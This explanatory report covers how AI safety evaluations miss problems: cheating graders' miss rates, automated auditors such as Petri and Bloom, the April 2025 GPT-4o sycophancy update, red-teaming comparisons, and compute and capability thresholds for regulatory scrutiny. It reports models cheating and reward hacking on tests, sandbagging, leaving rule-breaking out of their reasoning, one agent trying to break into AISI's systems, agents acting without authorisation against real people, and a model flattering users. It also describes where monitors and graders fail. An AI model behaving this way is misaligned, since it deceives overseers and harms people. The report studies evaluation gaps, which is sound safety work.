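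AISI revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its false-negative rate by running it on cases of cheating that people had found. Those cases may be easier to spot than the ones people missed, so this method could underestimate the rate. AISI doesn't publish the estimate, but it describes its results as lower bounds. If the grader missed 13% of cases, as METR's did for reward hacking, GPT-5.4's real cheating rate would be about 16%. If it missed half of them, the rate would be 28%.

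AISI also says that people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the scores, but it doesn't say what share of the transcripts they read. To its knowledge, no published result includes successful cheating, though this covers only cheating that its reviewers and tools could detect.

Two checks that require fewer resources did poorly. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, the models didn't reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Searching their written reasoning was also unreliable, because models often cheated without discussing it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the step that broke the rules.

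Security alerts can expose misbehaviour without anyone reading or grading a transcript. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model set off an alarm when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from 28 July 2026. The security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test, and the investigation found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Neither account shows that a grader would have missed the behaviour.

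Many of the checks that researchers add to graders can't find misses. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers wrote grading instructions for several kinds of misbehaviour, tried them on 100 random runs and revised them after checking the cases flagged as severe. They then had a second model challenge every severe flag, which removes false alarms but doesn't add cases that the first grader overlooked. They also compared the grades with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, the step that could reveal misses.

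Missed cheating can considerably change the result of an evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the estimates as 11.3 hours if detected cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. A successful cheat that the grader misses counts as a success by default, which raises the estimate. Missed sandbagging lowers the estimate and makes the model look less capable than it is.

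## What do automated behaviour tests miss that people or later use reveal?

Automated behaviour tests can miss common behaviours as well as rare ones. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with users, even though it made the model flatter people and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Developers usually check a new model's behaviour in three steps. First, they run fixed test sets, with the same questions for every model. Then they have other models hold probing conversations with the new model and grade the results. Finally, people read the transcripts graded most worrying and investigate further.

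### How models audit other models

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the second step. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test, such as an AI agent finding evidence of wrongdoing in its employer's files. An auditor model plays the user, simulates any software the tested model can use, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and Petri picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to read.

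Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used auditing agents of this kind to study behaviours such as self-preservation and whistleblowing for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The company has found these tools most useful when researchers both track the scores and read the transcripts carefully.

Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Given a description of the behaviour, a model works out what it would look like, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and runs them with the tested model. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure them, so a behaviour that Petri misses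 may never be tested with Bloom.

An automated test can miss a behaviour in three ways: no scenario brings it out, the judge doesn't recognise it, or its score is too low for anyone to read the transcript. Suppose a model has 20 worrying behaviours. The scenarios bring out 12, the judge recognises 9 of those, and 6 of those score high enough for someone to read the transcripts. Recall is then 6/20, or 30%.

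If the team also read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts, it might find some of the six behaviours that the judge missed or scored too low. It couldn't find the other eight this way, because they don't appear in any transcript.

### Behaviours that no scenario brings out

Petri's first release had 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic said were too few to explore many unusual cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. Two auditor models ran each seed once, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, 362 conversations have only about a 4% chance of including it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, the same behaviour would appear 50,000 times a week.

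Real audits should do better than this calculation suggests, because their seeds describe situations likely to provoke misbehaviour. But the seeds cover only situations that someone thought of.

More efficient searches find more of the behaviour being tested for. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses the scores from earlier conversations to revise the auditor's approach, and nudges the tested model's replies towards the behaviour. Across four models and eight behaviours, it did better than the standard method in 30 of 32 combinations, and it found harmful behaviours in more models than previous results had suggested. Because it nudges the replies, its results are better evidence that a behaviour can occur than of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

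Small changes in how the auditor sets up a scenario can also hide a behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test coding agents, with and without giving the auditor a real codebase to build its scenarios on. On a scale from 1 to 10, reward-hacking scores fell with the codebase from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairings scored at the bottom of the scale either way. A team that had used only the codebase version would have concluded that all four models rarely cheat. That conclusion might be right, since the experiment doesn't show which scores are closer to the models' behaviour in real work.

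Anthropic had a similar problem when it made Petri's scenarios more realistic, partly to stop models from recognising them as tests. It moved the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models' scores for taking drastic action without being asked then fell. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. A low score can therefore mean that a model noticed the opportunity and declined it, or that it never noticed it.

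Test results also depend on which model is the auditor. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become more and more cheerful over a conversation, then had four auditor models run the same scenarios on it and on an ordinary version. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the two versions' scores differed by only about one point, compared with about six for the other auditors. But GPT-5 seemed best at simulating complex technical environments, so a team that relies on any single auditor will probably miss something.

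### Behaviours that the grader does not recognise

Researchers can measure how often a grader misses by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Measured miss rates range from almost zero to almost 100%.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier trained for grading and three small general-purpose language models as graders on 596 responses to harmful requests. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) made 5,000 decisions about whether responses contained particular kinds of harm. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a grader with two human experts on 270 responses, and *SARSteer* (2025) makes a similar comparison on 500 responses from models that process audio.

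| Grader | Harmful, according to people | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, trained classifier | about 270 | 7 | 3% |
| Gao, three general models | about 270 | 95, 223 and 254 | 35%, 83% and 94% |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 146 | 76 | 52% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 195 | 26 | 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 186 | 3 | 2% |

Gao's results for general models are weak evidence of what a large, carefully instructed grader would miss, because Gao didn't tune the prompts or test any frontier models. The trained classifier also had an advantage, because its developers had built this dataset to validate it.

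Published miss rates can be misleading. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that only about 195 of those responses were harmful, so the miss rate among harmful responses was about 13%. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* was right in 93% of its decisions but missed more than half of the harmful cases.

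In 63 of that grader's 76 misses, the harmful material came in an educational or explanatory form. If a model usually presents harmful information this way, running the same grader on more of its responses won't help much, because the grader will tend to make the same mistake each time.

Automated graders can be too strict as well as too lenient. The one in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed only three harmful ones. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, used four graders, three of which missed more violations than they wrongly flagged. One of these three, Fanar, missed between 14 and 20 violations for every false alarm, or about five when the prompt included examples. The fourth grader, ChatGPT, made more false alarms than misses. One grader's safety filter also made it refuse to judge some answers, disproportionately bad ones.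 A team that leaves such refusals out of its results will therefore lose many of the bad answers it most needs to examine.

Most of these comparisons involve single responses, but an auditor's transcript can run to many turns. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 of Bloom's transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. This is good agreement, although the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes these two models made.

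A correlation doesn't give the miss rate, and 40 transcripts are too few to estimate it well. If 15 of them clearly showed the behaviour and the judge flagged them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

### Behaviours that score too low

A judge can detect a behaviour but score it too low to count in the results. Bloom's main measure counts only scores of 7 or more, so a model that scored 6 in every transcript would have a rate of zero. Bloom can also report the average score, which would reveal the problem.

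Average scores can hide rare but severe behaviour. Petri 2.0 scores each quality from 0 to 1. If one seed instruction out of 181 led to the worst possible behaviour with both auditors, and all the others led to none, the average would be below 0.006. A researcher reading the highest-scoring transcripts would see the behaviour immediately, but someone comparing average scores between models probably wouldn't. Anthropic warns that the absolute averages mean little because they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour.

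Scores near a cut-off can also depend on chance. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude models gave very consistent scores, but GPT-5's often varied. A judge that varies like this might give a transcript 7 on one reading and 5 on the next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

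OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release:

- **Offline tests**, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
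- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone, and chose to release it because users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

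The offline tests missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. The A/B tests missed it because they used thumbs-up ratings as one of their measures, and the update's training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to please people too much was therefore likely to do well in the A/B tests. Including more users would have made the results more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

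OpenAI knew about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers.

The criticism is fair in hindsight, but the strength of the warning at the time is hard to judge. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing turns out to be wrong. If they say this about most updates, their comments gave little reason to stop this one. The testers also hadn't identified the fault, so OpenAI would have had to investigate before it knew what to fix.

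The testers could notice anything about this version only because they tried every new model. If OpenAI had sent them only the models that did badly in automated tests, the trial users would have been the only people outside the development team to try it before its release. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

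### Comparing automated and human red-teaming

The best direct comparison available favours automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to get past a model's protections in 30 security challenges. They counted each person's work on one challenge as one case. Participants succeeded in 69.5% of the 347 cases where they used automation, and in 47.6% of the cases where they worked only by hand.

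In this study, automation meant people using scripts to send many requests, not models acting as auditors. More than half of the 347 cases also included some manual work. The success rate was 76.9% for purely automated cases and 63.1% for those that included manual work.

The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because participants chose their own approach and those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, partly because Mulla and colleagues labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a failure of the manual approach.

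Manual work had a higher success rate than automation on five of the 30 challenges, and people who succeeded by hand were usually faster. On some of those five, so few participants used automation that the difference could easily be due to chance.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is difficult to compare human and automated attacks. Human participants range from beginners to experts, so their average result understates what a skilled attacker could do. Automated methods also often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, and the cost per attempt differs greatly. A fair test would give both sides the same amount of money or time.

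A comparison of automated and human testing would also have to record which failures each found that the other missed. A higher success rate doesn't show this. Suppose automation finds 70 of 100 failures and people find 48. If all 48 are among the 70, human testers add nothing, but if 20 of them are new, using both raises recall from 70% to 90%. Mulla and colleagues don't report this overlap.

A security challenge also confirms each success automatically, which suits a script that tries hundreds of variations. The GPT-4o update had no such signal for sycophancy, because nobody knew to look for it. Most of the evidence that people notice what automated tests miss comes from individual cases, such as this one and the obvious reward hacking that METR found after its graders had passed over it. These cases show that this happens but not how often. Measuring how often would require models with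 known faults, such as the 56 models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which were built for testing auditors.

### When benchmark scores choose what gets audited

Automated scores can also decide which safety improvements receive a fuller check. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described such a pipeline in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that would reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which went through these steps:

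1. Train the model with the method for about 30 minutes and score it on three to five benchmarks for the problem.
2. Reject the method if the model has become clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.
3. Rank the remaining methods by their benchmark scores.
4. From the top three, choose the one that does best on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.
5. Audit that method with Petri and try it on a larger model.

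In the main experiment, ten methods reached the last step, one for each problem. They made the models safer in almost every audit, so the pipeline finds methods that work, but the results provide less information about the methods it rejected.

The ranking can discard a method because of a single benchmark. For each benchmark, the researchers calculate the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

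c = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

They then combine the k benchmarks with a geometric mean, S = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k). If a method fails to improve on just one benchmark, it scores zero, so a method that achieves 80%, 80% and 0% ranks below one that achieves 10% on all three. This rule guards against narrow fixes, but it discards the better method if the third benchmark is a poor measure of the problem.

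To see how well the ranking predicts the audit, the researchers ran Petri on four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two problems. Prompt injection means following instructions hidden in the material that a model is processing. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
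| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones, but the top-scoring methods did about as well in the audit as those near the middle. If this pattern is general, the top half of each leaderboard contains dozens of methods that might match the winner in an audit, and perhaps some that would beat it. With only eight methods, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether audit performance stops improving above the middle of the ranking or just improves more slowly.

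In another of their experiments, the benchmarks did not identify the safer method. They repeated the search on two problems, power seeking and sycophancy, but let the agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. For power seeking, the best surprising method tied with the original winner on the benchmarks, at 41%, but was far safer in the audit. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher than the original winner on the benchmarks (34% against 23%) but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

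The extra benchmark in step 4 doesn't always catch a method that works only on certain tests. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other benchmarks for the same problem. The method achieved 69.4% on the benchmark that the main experiment used for step 4, so that check would have missed the poor results on the other two.

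The capability check in step 2 misses some damage because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check also covers only three kinds of ability, so it can't detect damage to others. The pipeline can't start on a problem without a benchmark, which Chen and colleagues consider a serious limitation for new or rare failures.

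Auditing every method avoids the losses from benchmark ranking. Chen and colleagues did this in later runs on two larger models, using Petri to score each of 567 trained versions on ten problems over 548 conversations. Benchmarks would have been less practical, because covering ten problems would have taken 30 to 50 separate tests per version. But the agents were now trying to improve the Petri score itself, so it was no longer an independent check. If Petri's auditor never brought out a behaviour, or its judge didn't recognise it, fixing that behaviour wouldn't improve the score. Only another kind of test, a human tester or later use could reveal it.

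## Which models escape scrutiny when compute or test scores decide who is examined?

A law that selects models for scrutiny by training compute misses highly capable models that needed relatively little of it. Anthropic says California's threshold missed most of the Claude models the company released in 2026. Test scores catch some of the models that compute misses, but they also have gaps.

### How the compute thresholds work

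Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer performs to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common estimate for the main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the run takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's 10²⁶.

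According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, as well as the original training run. A model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the state's threshold. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Neither total includes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, although many models do better when they reason for longer.

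The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaches.

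California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (National Law Review). The company must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists these last two requirements among the law's four main duties.

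Developers that cross California's threshold must make disclosures, but these don't necessarily involve a close examination of the model. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, so a company could comply by describing a very light assessment. The EU requires more of developers that cross its threshold, because they must test the model.

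New York and Illinois have also enacted laws for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

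### Why legislators chose compute

California's criteria for reviewing the definition show why compute is attractive. The California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* lists three: how early a developer can know whether the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Compute does well on the first two. A developer can predict the total before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the planned run, whereas a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. Counting operations also takes almost no work, and people have little to dispute once the records are available.

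Outside verification is weaker because AI companies usually keep these records secret. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An outsider relying on public estimates could therefore have concluded that the law covered models that were below the threshold.

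The main objection is that capability depends on much more than the size of the training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that larger pretraining runs are the main source of progress, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. The bill text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. That finding addresses only part of the problem, because the models that exposed the gap in these regulations came from one of the largest AI companies.

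### What a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the total that California counts. Many of the models were considerably below the threshold.

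If all those Claude releases deserved a close examination, a screen at 10²⁶ would have had a recall below 50%. Weighting the models by capability might give a higher recall. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is consistent with the largest models, such as Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. The screen may therefore have caught the most capable Claude models and missed mainly weaker ones, though it would still have missed some that were at the frontier when they came out.

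If Anthropic has trained any model above the compute threshold, it is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, but it must publish transparency reports only for the models above the threshold. If it hasn't trained one, none of these duties applies. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models regardless, so a model the law doesn't cover may still be examined closely, but the public then depends on the company choosing to do so.

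The gap extends beyond Anthropic. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, outside the rules. The incident is therefore a serious example of a false negative.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently. But algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls like this:

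| Time | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 15 months of progress, so legislators would have to divide it by six every year to keep up. The lower thresholds would also cover more and more models that pose little risk, because an inefficiently trained model can use 2 × 10²⁵ operations and still be less capable than a newer one that used half as many.

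Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. A revenue test like California's would exempt many smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports a narrow law but says the law's value depends on the state continuing to update its definition of "frontier". Both concerns are easier to address if the threshold is only one of several triggers.

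### Other triggers

One alternative is to screen companies instead of models. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold based on annual spending would easily cover Anthropic and therefore every Claude model, however efficiently it was trained. It would miss a small company that produces a dangerous model cheaply, for example by fine-tuning an open one.

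OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He meant these limits to slow development until oversight catches up, but a regulator could use the same measure as a screen. That screen would reflect better pretraining algorithms but not anything done to the model afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A threshold between their losses would have selected GPT-4.5 for scrutiny and missed o3, the more capable model. The comparison is only approximate, because the companies measure loss on different data and the capability tests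 used different settings.

The triggers fail on different models:

| Trigger | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Compute per model | Efficiently trained models |
| Company revenue or spending | Capable models from small companies |
| Pretraining loss | Models that gained most from reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | Abilities that the tests do not measure |
| Public release | Models that a company uses only internally |

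The last gap already matters. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest public Claude. California requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others. The risk assessments that large developers send to the state cover internal use, but again only for models above 10²⁶ operations.

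Examining any model that meets at least one of several triggers raises recall, because a model escapes only if it meets none of them. It also creates more work for examiners. The EU already has a version of this. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, but someone at the Commission has to notice the model first.

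California may come to rely less on screening. In November 2026, the state released recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If every model had to meet the same baseline, no threshold could exempt one, but examiners would still have to decide which models to study most closely. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

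Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests looking inside the companies as well, by tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access that its own risk teams have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an assessment of this kind, shows a limit of the approach. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

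### When companies do a full assessment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use a compute threshold. OpenAI decides which deployments the framework covers before either of its two stages, the frequent automated evaluations and the expert-led deep dives. The framework covers only deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Every frontier model intended for outside users qualifies, and so does any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if OpenAI uses it only internally. Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) qualify only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly, so someone at OpenAI has to notice the rise before the model goes through the tests designed to detect it.

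To bring out a model's full ability, OpenAI runs the automated evaluations with the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This raises recall, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a capability.

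In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has one. A low score on such a test can clear the model, while a high score calls for more evidence. This is a reasonable use of a first-stage test, but the test needs very high recall.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a more explicit screen in its 2024 and 2025 versions. A preliminary assessment compared each new model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. The new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. If two successive models each doubled effective compute, the second would therefore need a comprehensive assessment. Version 3,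 from February 2026, introduced company-wide risk reports every three to six months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set low enough to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level. If that level corresponds to a score of 80 and scores usually rise by 10 points between rounds of testing, the threshold should be 70 or lower.

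These rules can miss different models. Under Anthropic's older rule, if a model fell just short of a dangerous level, a successor with three times the effective compute could cross that level without a comprehensive assessment. DeepMind's alert should catch that successor, since it depends on how close a model is to the dangerous level rather than how much it has improved. But the alert fails if a model's score jumps from 65 to 85 between rounds, and the company learns of the capability only at the next test. Regular reports don't depend on a score, but a model can be in use for months before the next report.

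### How well scores predict what people find

All these rules work only if the scores track the capability in question. The funder Open Philanthropy has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

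A general index is the cheapest kind of capability screen. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one number, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

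score = σ(α × (θ − d))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the attention example, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model with θ = 2 should score 73% on a benchmark with d = 1 and α = 1. The method can compare models that took different tests. But it gives each model only one θ, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at judgement can get the same value as one that is good at both.

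Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) compares two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index. When people at Epoch graded them on tasks from Epoch's own research, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard expected of employees and Astra 65%. A screen based on the index would treat the two models almost identically, whatever its threshold. The tasks came from a single organisation and didn't involve dangerous abilities, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence of how often a safety screen would fail. It does show that models with nearly the same index score can differ considerably at complex work, the kind of ability that matters for judging whether a model could speed up AI research.

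Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time.

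Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. The risk determines which of the two a safety screen should measure. The floor matters when a model might make a dangerous mistake in a hospital, and a single-try score of 97% makes the model look safer than it is. But someone using a model to build a weapon can keep trying, so a screen for that risk should measure the ceiling. A model that succeeds at a task on only 20% of tries has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. Requiring consistency would make this model look harmless, so a test for dangerous capabilities should count the best result from many attempts.

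### When a high score overstates the danger

Screens can also wrongly flag a model that gives little practical help. OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns meaningful help to novices, which automated tests approximate with questions about laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a closer examination in which novices attempt a simulated version of a laboratory procedure, some with access to a model and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates.

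*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked on tasks that stood in for parts of a virology procedure. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Models of that period already did well on biology benchmarks, so their scores seem to have overstated how much the models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

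The trial is weaker evidence of a false alarm than the headline result suggests. Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on completion runs from a reduction of more than three-quarters to nearly a threefold increase. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company that used this trial to clear a model could still be missing a substantial effect.

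A trial like this also takes months, so by the time it ends, developers may have released several stronger models that have only been through the automated tests. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. That policy reduces the chance of missing a model that gives real help, but it also leads to some false alarms, which take time and result in unnecessary safeguards.

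## How should the threshold be set?

A team can set a threshold to fix the examiners' workload, to minimise the total of misses and false alarms, weighted by how serious each is, or to guarantee a minimum recall. The three rules can give very different thresholds for the same screen.

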